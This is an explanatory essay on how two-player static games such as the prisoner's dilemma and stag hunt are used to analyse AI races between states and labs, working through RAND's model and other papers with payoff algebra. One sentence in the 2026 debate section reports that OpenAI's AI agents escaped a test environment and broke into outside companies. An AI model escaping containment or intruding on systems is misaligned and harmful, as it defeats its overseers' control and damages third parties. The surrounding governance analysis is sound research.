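# Two-Player Static Games and Their Limits in Analysing AI Governance

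## What is a two-player static game, and why is it used for AI rivalry?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a two-player static game, which is about the simplest model in the field, each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine what each player gets. Zagare's introductory chapter *Game Theory* traces the field to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Scholars of war and diplomacy took up game theory soon afterwards, during the Cold War.

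Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the same small models to the rivalry between the United States and China, and to the rivalry between the companies that build the most capable AI systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In both cases, the worry is roughly that everyone might be safer if development went more slowly, but nobody slows down. A central question of AI governance is whether laws or treaties could change that, and people often use the vocabulary of these games to debate it.

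### Players, choices and payoffs

A player is whoever makes one of the choices. Zagare says a player can be an individual or any group that acts as a coherent unit, so a president, a state or an alliance could each be a player. He cites Snyder and Diesing's 1977 study of the crisis before the First World War, which treats Russia and France as one player and Austria and Germany as the other.

In the AI versions, each player can usually either hold back (slow down, test for longer, keep a dangerous capability unreleased) or race. Game theorists call these choices "cooperate" and "defect", without implying praise or blame.

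A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. Often only the ranking matters, so the best outcome might be 4 and the worst 1, but 4 need not be twice as good as 2. Zagare calls such payoffs ordinal. Cardinal payoffs also measure how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, and a few questions require them.

When both players rank the outcomes in the same way, four letters cover every case:

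- R, the reward, goes to each player when both hold back.
- T, the temptation, goes to a player who races while the other holds back.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who holds back while the other races.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player when both race.

A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

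The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* derives payoffs from a small example about building nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that builds the bomb before its rival takes 2 from it. If neither builds, each gets R = 0. A lone builder gets T = 2 − 1 = 1, and its rival gets S = −2. If both build, each bears the cost and takes nothing, so each gets P = −1.

To solve a game like this, we start with A's choice. If B holds back, A compares R with T. If B races, A compares S with P. A choice that wins both comparisons is a dominant strategy, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same two comparisons. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The asterisks below mark the equilibria.

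### Four rankings, four games

The prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T > R > P > S. Its name comes from a story about two suspects interrogated separately, which the Princeton mathematician A. W. Tucker told to psychology students.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2* |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing gives A more in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Holding back together isn't an equilibrium, because either player can then get 4 instead of 3 by switching to racing. Zagare uses the same numbers for an arms race and notes the oddity that two rational players do worse than two irrational ones.

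In the stag hunt, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The payoffs rank R > T ≥ P > S.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4* | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2* |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back as well (4 against 3). If B races, A prefers to race (2 against 1). Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one plainly better than the other for both players. (In the plainest telling a rabbit is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so T equals P. The equilibria are the same.)

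What A should do depends on how likely B is to hold back. Call that probability p. Holding back is the better bet when

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

The payoffs must be cardinal here, meaning that their sizes matter and not only their order. With the numbers in the matrix, the threshold is one half. If holding back alone were ruinous, worth −7 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 9/10. Two players who both want the stag may then still hunt rabbits because neither is 90% sure that the other will hold back.

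In chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The payoffs rank T > R > S > P.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4* |
| A races | 4, 2* | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A races, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If B races, A holds back, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1, because a crash is the worst outcome. In each of the two marked equilibria, one player wins and the other holds back. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, add a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise, and note that a player can win only by risking its own worst outcome.

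Deadlock has the ranking T > P > R > S.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3* |

Racing is dominant in a deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because A gets 4 rather than 2 if B holds back and 3 rather than 1 if B races. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from a treaty to hold back. Someone who watches two rivals race can't tell from their behaviour alone whether they are in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which trust has failed.

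### What the analyst takes for granted

"Static" means that each player chooses once, with no later round in which to reward or punish the other. "Simultaneous" means that neither player knows the other's choice when making their own, so A may move a month before B as long as B doesn't find out before choosing. "Complete information" means that both players know all the payoffs, including each other's.

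A static game rests on strong assumptions. Zagare and Slantchev report the criticism that static games are poorly suited to international crises, because moves and countermoves decide how a crisis ends. They also describe Taylor's 1976 result that, for a restricted set of strategies, rational players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they care enough about future rounds.

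Anyone who draws one of the matrices above for AI also accepts the following, usually without writing it down:

- There are two players, and nobody else's choices affect the result. That leaves out third countries, and also developers who publish their models for anyone to download.
- Each player has one mind. Yet in September 2026, as The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called at the United Nations for international cooperation, which President Trump rejected in his own address. It isn't obvious which of them holds the American payoffs.
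- There are two choices, with nothing in between. Amodei has since proposed, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. A company that did this would be neither stopping nor quite racing.
- The payoffs stay fixed. Being first is worth the same whether the decisive breakthrough is ten years off or a month away.
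- Both sides see the same matrix, and see it correctly. If Washington believes that Beijing would race whatever happens, while Beijing would in fact match restraint, the two aren't in the same game.
- Both choose rationally. Zagare means something modest by this: players pursue the goals they have, and the goals themselves may be foolish.

These games are also non-cooperative, a condition that matters for remedies because it means the players can't make binding promises. Zagare thinks this is why such games appeal to scholars of interstate conflict, since no higher authority enforces agreements between states.

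### The prisoner's dilemma in the debate of 2026

Of the four games, the prisoner's dilemma comes up most readily in public argument about AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma" and extended it to countries, saying that whoever slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

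In September Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him within a day. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow there, described the companies' position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them another reason to keep going. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* gave a similar example. If OpenAI gives its next model six more months of safety testing while Anthropic or Google carries on at full speed, OpenAI could lose its lead.

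Applied to states, the argument is usually that if "we" don't build it, "they" will, and that would be worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth in Root's game, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, works out a two-country model in full and finds a prisoner's dilemma.

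Most popular accounts of AI rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma don't establish that it is one. They show that everyone prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race (R > P) and that slowing alone is worse than racing together (P > S), but both are also true in a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a company would still race if it knew for certain that its rivals had stopped (T > R). That may well be true of companies chasing trillion-dollar valuations, but it needs its own argument. Connor Martin's wording, if anything, suggests the opposite. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an assurance that the rival will hold back gives a company no reason to do the same, because racing against a rival that has stopped is its best outcome.

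Not everyone chooses the prisoner's dilemma. Babic and Wong (2026) argue that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. The stag is partly the joint prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That result can't come from a prisoner's dilemma played once. It requires either a different ranking of the outcomes or repeated play. In his newspaper column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth starts with the prisoner's dilemma for companies and for the two powers, decides that chicken fits better because AI could slip out of control by accident, and then hopes that Washington and Beijing will "start playing" a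 stag hunt.

### Why the form appeals

The model's brevity must be part of the reason it is used for AI rivalry. Axios described the whole model in one sentence that a reader who has never seen a matrix can follow.

The prisoner's dilemma also explains how a bad outcome can arise without bad people. Zagare credits it with helping to explain why great states sometimes run costly arms races that leave them no safer. For AI, it explains how the heads of laboratories could sincerely call their products dangerous and still keep building them. That explanation is convenient for the companies, and some observers don't accept it. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't. In his view, the important players are the small firms that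 the two-company matrix leaves out.

Possible remedies follow almost directly from the inequalities. Suppose a government fines any company that races, reducing its payoff by f. T becomes T − f and P becomes P − f. If f is larger than both T − R and P − S, holding back becomes the dominant strategy, which removes the dilemma. A fine that exceeds only T − R turns the game into a stag hunt, where companies may still race out of fear that others will ignore the law. A fine that exceeds only P − S turns it into chicken.

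The companies and their sympathisers now make roughly this case for regulation. Financial Express argues that if the same rules bind every developer, safety stops being a competitive disadvantage. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of each other, and that Amodei wants those limits in law because nothing else would "ensure universal compliance". They add that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after his September essay.

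No higher authority can fine governments, so the remedies proposed for states are mostly inspection and the threat of a response. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that each first decide how much oversight to impose on their own AI industry. They then face each other repeatedly until AGI arrives, choosing each time whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. In this model, restraint can hold under some conditions, above all when each side can detect the other's cheating and still has time to punish it. A static game can't represent this sequence, because each player chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice.

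## What does a fully worked two-country model say, and what must it assume?

A 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon models two countries and derives the ranking of outcomes from four quantities rather than assuming it. Although the study's title refers to a prisoner's dilemma, the game can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how the four quantities compare.

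### From four quantities to a matrix

Each country chooses between two strategies, Baseline and Accelerated. Accelerating means going faster by moving resources away from risk mitigation. Baseline isn't a pause. AGI arrives whatever the two countries choose, and exactly one of them develops it first. The four quantities are:

- A, the payoff to the country that gets there first. It lumps together everything gained from developing and using AGI, discounted to the present.
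- B, the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology afterwards.
- x, the chance that a country on Baseline gets there first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and one half. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance.
- c, a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control over the AI, and instability between great powers that escalates to conflict.

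A country's expected payoff is its chance of being first times A, plus its chance of being second times B, minus c if anyone accelerated. With holding back as Baseline and racing as Accelerated, that gives:

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

RAND estimates none of the four quantities, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. If both countries stay on Baseline, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If one accelerates alone, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 before the shared cost, and the cautious country expects 4. With c = 1 the matrix is a prisoner's dilemma:

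| c = 1 | Country 2: Baseline | Country 2: Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: Baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1: Accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5* |

With c = 3 it is a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game:

| c = 3 | Country 2: Baseline | Country 2: Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: Baseline | 6, 6* | 1, 5 |
| Country 1: Accelerated | 5, 1 | 3, 3* |

To see where the change happens, subtract the payoff for holding back from the payoff for accelerating:

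If the rival holds back: T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the rival accelerates: P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The expression (0.5 − x)(A − B) is what a country gains by speeding up: the improvement in its chance of being first, times the difference between first and second place. In the example it is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates gains 2 but brings on the cost c. Against an accelerating rival it gains the same 2 for nothing, because c is coming anyway. So the matrix is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a stag hunt if c is above 2. (The study's appendix mixes up which of its inequalities make acceleration dominant, but the threshold itself is correct.)

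On either side of the threshold, both countries prefer mutual Baseline to mutual acceleration by exactly c, and a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is.

### How easily the answer flips

In the model, cooperation is possible even when the danger is much smaller than the prize, although RAND's verbal summary, which compares the benefits of being first with the risks of accelerating, suggests that the danger must be bigger. In the example, first place is worth 8 more than second place, and a loss of 3 is enough for a stag hunt. Even if the cautious side had no chance of winning (x = 0), the gain from speeding up would be only half of A − B, or 4.

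The chance x matters as much as the danger:

| x | Gain from accelerating | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.2 | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | stag hunt | stag hunt |

Near the threshold, tiny changes in the parameters can change the game. If c is 1.9, raising x from 0.25 to 0.27 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But x depends on how much safety work slows a developer down and how close the rival is, and nobody could estimate it to within two percentage points.

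The change of name is less dramatic than it sounds, though. With these payoffs, a country in a stag hunt should hold back only if the probability that its rival will do the same is above 2/c. That threshold is 95% at c = 2.1, just inside the stag hunt, 67% at c = 3 and 20% at c = 10. A government that trusts its rival only moderately would not hold back at either c = 1.9 or c = 2.1, although a treaty could sustain itself at c = 2.1.

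Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to deploy first, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes in its model of two players racing to deploy AGI. In RAND's terms, sharing narrows A − B. Suppose each country promised to hand over 2.5 of its 10 if it won, and the other believed it. A would fall to 7.5, B would rise to 4.5, and the gain from accelerating would drop from 2 to 0.75. With c = 1, that turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if neither country becomes more afraid of AGI.

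### The limitations RAND lists

The study ends with eleven assumptions that future work could alter. They differ a lot in how much damage they do.

Some of these assumptions only affect the model's numbers. RAND treats the danger as independent of the reward, but a more powerful AGI might bring more of both, in which case A and c rise together and the same threshold applies. If speed adds little risk, c shrinks. If AGI might never arrive, every payoff shrinks in the same proportion and the ranking stays the same, as long as neither country's choice affects the odds of arrival.

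Others change the game itself. RAND mentions, for example, that lagging developers might profit from the leader's efforts so much that second place is better than first, or that rushing might cause accidents and a public backlash that stalls the country in a hurry. It also notes that two accelerating countries may create more danger than one. Starting from c = 1, the payoffs become:

| Change | T | R | P | S | Game |
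|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Second place is better (B = 12) | 9.5 | 11 | 10 | 10.5 | holding back is dominant |
| Rushing backfires (x = 0.6) | 4.2 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | holding back is dominant |
| c is 1 if one accelerates, 4 if both do | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | chicken |

One of the extensions proposed in RAND's study is enough to produce a game of chicken. This is surprising because the study's appendix dismisses chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI, which is fair for the model as written. The extension isn't far-fetched, since two rushed projects plausibly carry more risk of an accident or a war than one.

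Payoffs may also differ between the two countries. Suppose c is 1 for one country, perhaps because it can push some of the harm onto others, and 3 for its rival. The first country accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would have kept an agreement, but it accelerates too because it knows the first will. A race therefore occurs even if only one country's c is below the threshold.

A matrix of this kind can't address the remaining limitations. Governments may move one after the other, and the order can matter. With c = 3, a country that visibly commits to Baseline first can rely on its rival to follow, because the rival then gets 6 by matching and 5 by accelerating. This removes the problem of trust. With c = 1, committing first achieves nothing. Private information, differing perceptions of the same facts, and additional players also need a different model. So does splitting the race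 into parts, since RAND cites evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China about spreading them through its economy. The study relaxes one assumption in a second model, where the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives.

Countries also have more than two options. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND publication, propose that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, including by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither Baseline nor Accelerated describes what either country does in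 that bargain.

### A cost that doesn't depend on who wins

The model also assumes, though RAND doesn't list this, that both countries incur c in full whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious country gets to AGI first. This may matter more than most of the assumptions RAND does list. It makes sense for the danger of war, since a race can start a war whoever is ahead. It makes much less sense for loss of control over a hastily built AGI, because nobody has completed one if the cautious country gets there first.

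Suppose instead that the cost c arises only when an accelerating country wins. In the worked example, accelerating against a cautious rival then leads to c only 75% of the time, so the net gain is 2 − 0.75c. Accelerating against an accelerating rival raises the chance of a rushed AGI from 75% to 100%, so it now adds to the expected cost, and the net gain is 2 − 0.25c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma until c reaches about 2.7, then a stag hunt until c reaches 8. Beyond that, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

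So the result that acceleration is always the best response to acceleration comes from how RAND models the cost. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the winner's safety level determine the chance of catastrophe, and finds conditions under which each state would pause even if the other raced. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Both race when the risk is low enough, but when it is high enough perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, partly because a company that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster.

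### Is the model "mathematically neutral"?

RAND describes the model several times as "mathematically neutral", and its introduction calls the model an objective way for policymakers to discuss the issue. This is partly justified, because the algebra doesn't fix A, B, x or c. Someone who fears losing to China and someone who fears losing control of AI can put in their own numbers and see exactly where they disagree. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the newsletter that announced the study, was also more careful than the study's title, saying that a prisoner's dilemma "could" play out.

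But the structure settles several of the disputed questions before anyone chooses a number.

The model assumes that AGI is certain to arrive. It subtracts nothing from the payoffs for AGI built at the Baseline pace, so c measures only the extra danger from rushing. If AGI did a further 100 of harm at any pace, all four payoffs would drop by 100 and the game would be the same. A person who thinks AGI is extremely dangerous however carefully it is built would therefore have to enter a small c, and would get a prisoner's dilemma and a recommendation to accelerate. That person wants nobody to build AGI, but the model doesn't include that option.

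The gap between A and B depends on the assumption of a single winner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that several actors might reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, or that espionage and independent discovery might make it impossible to monopolise. If there is a 60% chance that the two countries arrive so close together that each gets 6, the gain from accelerating falls from 2 to 0.8, and with c = 1 the game is a stag hunt.

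If the two countries are symmetric, both would welcome an agreement, but if they differ, one may not. Suppose one country has more computing power and that this matters more in a sprint, so it wins 80% of the time if both accelerate but only half the time if both choose Baseline. With c = 1, it expects 7.4 from mutual acceleration and 6 from mutual restraint, so it would turn down a treaty. Its rival expects 2.6 and 6, so it would badly want one. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also shows in a footnote that, if the danger is small, the favoured side can be in a deadlock when the other isn't.

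A lead also means that no single x can describe both countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader. With its illustrative numbers, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because most of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source disappears as the gap closes. The leader has room for some caution, but a follower that holds back falls further behind. A little behavioural evidence suggests that position matters in this way. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, though a laboratory game differs greatly from a national AI programme.

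RAND's model assumes that governments set a priority and their companies follow it, which is probably its hardest assumption to defend at the moment. On 29 September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. The US government could announce a Baseline strategy without having any obvious way to carry it out.

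This affects the other country's decision. At c = 3, Beijing should hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that American development will stay on Baseline. If it trusts Washington completely but thinks American companies are only 60% likely to comply, it should still accelerate.

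## Why do analysts with the same kind of matrix disagree about which game is being played?

RAND's two-country model can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how dangerous it is to rush. Other analysts apply the same kind of matrix to the United States and China and reach conclusions ranging from mutual sabotage to a voluntary pause. Most of the disagreement is about whether T is larger than R, meaning whether a country does better by racing than by holding back when its rival holds back.

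### Five analyses of one rivalry

Root begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds complications. AGI-derived "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. Only the last addition, a cumulative risk of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

Repetition makes things worse, which is surprising because patient players can often sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But they need a later round in which to punish cheating, and a country that expects a wonder weapon to settle the contest may not count on a later round.

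*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes shared catastrophe part of the game from the start. Each side either builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field) or doesn't. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1, and a catastrophe −d to both sides. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so winning and losing cancel out and only the catastrophe remains:

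R = 0

T = (1 − q) − qd

P = −qd

S = −(1 − q) − qd

Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when q is above 1/(1 + d). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%:

| q (with d = 9) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | stag hunt |

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with, so in his view deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In the essay's model, the 50% figure is right only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (d = 1). The threshold doesn't depend on the payoff for losing, so fear of defeat can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

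Ash's worry still affects how much a country needs to trust its rival. With q at 20%, it should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, it would need to be at least 71% confident.

The weak point is d. One reader of the essay replied that winning might be as good as doom is bad, and that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may see it that way. The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If each project had an independent 20% chance of causing one, mutual building would be worth −3.24, less than the −2.6 for holding back alone, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

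Roussel and colleagues add a lead for one side and a prize of variable size. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and an uncontrolled superintelligence −C to everyone. W runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes all), and C can be larger than 1. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys, but improves the chance of winning. Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched states when W is 1 and speed strongly affects who wins:

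- If C is below about 1.6, both race, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, it is a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If W falls to 0.7, the two boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A fourth case can arise when one side has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides chose the same policy. When C is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though its rival races, and the rival races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

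The paper presents this as a case for a moratorium, but a state that pauses in the model can still win, and if both pause, one of them wins safely. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to RAND's Baseline than to a ban.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of people who want to race and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence really would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that can defeat any army is also the most dangerous one to lose control of, and whoever does control it could seize power at home. The countries therefore face what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, which is a stag hunt. Their example payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (The printed matrix fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

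With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This fits their claim that verification can be far from perfect. But in another example in their paper, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of developing it if the United States doesn't. If the United States cares only about survival and regards both outcomes as equally fatal, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

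The two examples differ mainly in how bad it is to hold back alone. In the matrix, this is barely worse than a mutual race, but it could be far worse if it gave the rival a decisive military advantage. If the payoff for holding back alone (S) were −100, a player would need to be 93% confident that the rival would also hold back.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that the game is a stag hunt depends on the assumption that states seek security, not supremacy. A state that seeks only security gains nothing from dominating others, so racing alone brings it only danger. Katzke and Futerman also think that rational states that recognised each other as rational would need little enforcement. This doesn't follow, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium of a stag hunt, and two rational players can end up there.

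Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, follow up their case for mutual restraint by arguing that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such inspection is most useful in a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back and needs only to know that the other will. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an inspector without the power to punish would not stop either side from racing.

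| Analysis | Choices | Payoff ranking | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | cooperate or sabotage | T > R > P > S at first | mutual sabotage | whether the two share the risk of catastrophe |
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | build or don't | R > T > P > S if q > 1/(1 + d) | a pause can hold | how bad doom is compared with winning |
| Roussel and colleagues | race or pause | depends on C, W and the lead | four possible cases | C can exceed the value of winning |
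| Katzke and Futerman | start a project or refrain | R > T > P > S | a pause can hold | states want security, not supremacy |
| Martin and Kelly | restrain or race | not a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | restraint is rational | others can verify restraint |

Nobody has measured the quantities in the last column, and the available evidence is ambiguous. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order and the safety summits that followed. China-US Focus interprets Washington's later shift from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas" as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States puts its own interests first. But a government might also accelerate because it thinks the danger is small or is sure that its rival won't stop. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* argues that the variables behind the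 payoffs determine which game two rivals are in. On that view, analysts who disagree about the benefits and harms of AI should expect to disagree about the game.

### When a player doesn't know which game it is in

A government has the same problem as the analysts but also has to act. Take a stag hunt with T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1, and let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back gives an expected payoff of 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p. Racing gives 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when p is 2/3 or more.

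Suppose the government also thinks there is a probability m that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which T is 7 and the other payoffs are the same. Its best choice depends on whose payoffs are uncertain.

If a player is unsure of its own payoffs, perhaps because it doesn't know how dangerous a solo race would be, the average value of T is 5 + 2m. It should then hold back only if p, the probability that the rival holds back, is at least 2/(3 − 2m). If m is above one half, it should race even if it is certain that the rival will hold back.

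A rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs will certainly race, and only one with stag-hunt payoffs might hold back. A government that is unsure which payoffs its rival has therefore needs to be at least 2/[3(1 − m)] confident that they are stag-hunt payoffs before it holds back itself.

| m | Confidence needed if own payoffs are in doubt | Confidence needed in a stag-hunt rival if its payoffs are in doubt |
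|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 71% | 74% |
| 25% | 80% | 89% |
| 33% | 86% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | no level is enough |

So a government that is two-thirds sure it is in a stag hunt may still be right to race. (With T = 10 in the prisoner's dilemma, doubt about its own payoffs would matter more than doubt about the rival's.)

Games of this kind have incomplete information, meaning that at least one player doesn't know some of the payoffs. In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi worked out the standard way to solve them. He imagined that chance moves first and gives each player a "type", which fixes its payoffs. Each player learns its own type but not the other's, and both know how likely each type is. A strategy is then a plan with one action for each type. Two plans form what is now called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if every type does as well as it can given the other player's plan.

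Suppose each country is tempted (T = 7) with probability m and cautious (T = 5) otherwise. Tempted countries always race. Cautious countries can hold back in equilibrium only if the chance that the other country is also cautious is at least 2/3. If m is 30%, cautious countries can hold back, and if they do, both countries hold back 49% of the time. If m is 40%, every country races, even though there is a 36% chance that both are cautious and would have kept an agreement if each had known the other's type.

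Information can make restraint possible again in the second case. Suppose that cautious countries always accept outside audits of their AI laboratories and that tempted countries accept them half the time. If both countries accept, the chance that a given country is tempted falls from 40% to 25%, which is low enough for restraint. The 2026 RAND study of mutual restraint gives a practical reason to expect something similar, since a state that can't monitor its own AI industry can't prove to others that it is complying. The study also found that restraint can fail even when it is preferable, because one rival doubts that the other will make its actions verifiable.

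Harsanyi's method requires both players to have the same list of possible types and to attach the same probabilities to them before learning their own type. Hypergames, which Peter Bennett introduced in 1977, drop that requirement. Each player has its own picture of the game, and the pictures can differ in the payoffs, the available choices or the list of players. One side may think the choice is between speed and caution while the other is also considering sabotage.

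Suppose, using the forum essay's numbers, that country A puts the chance of losing control at 20%, country B puts it at 5%, and each assumes the other agrees. A sees a stag hunt, trusts B to see the same and holds back. B sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. By its own estimate, A gets −2.6 instead of the 0 it expected. If A had known B's estimate, it would have raced too and got −1.8.

The two countries disagree about a technical fact, and neither has misjudged the other's ambitions. Inspections wouldn't help, because B would race even if it could see A holding back, but evidence that raised B's estimate above 10% would help. This gives rivals a reason to share research on AI risk before they negotiate, perhaps a better one than goodwill.

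### Choosing a policy when the game is in doubt

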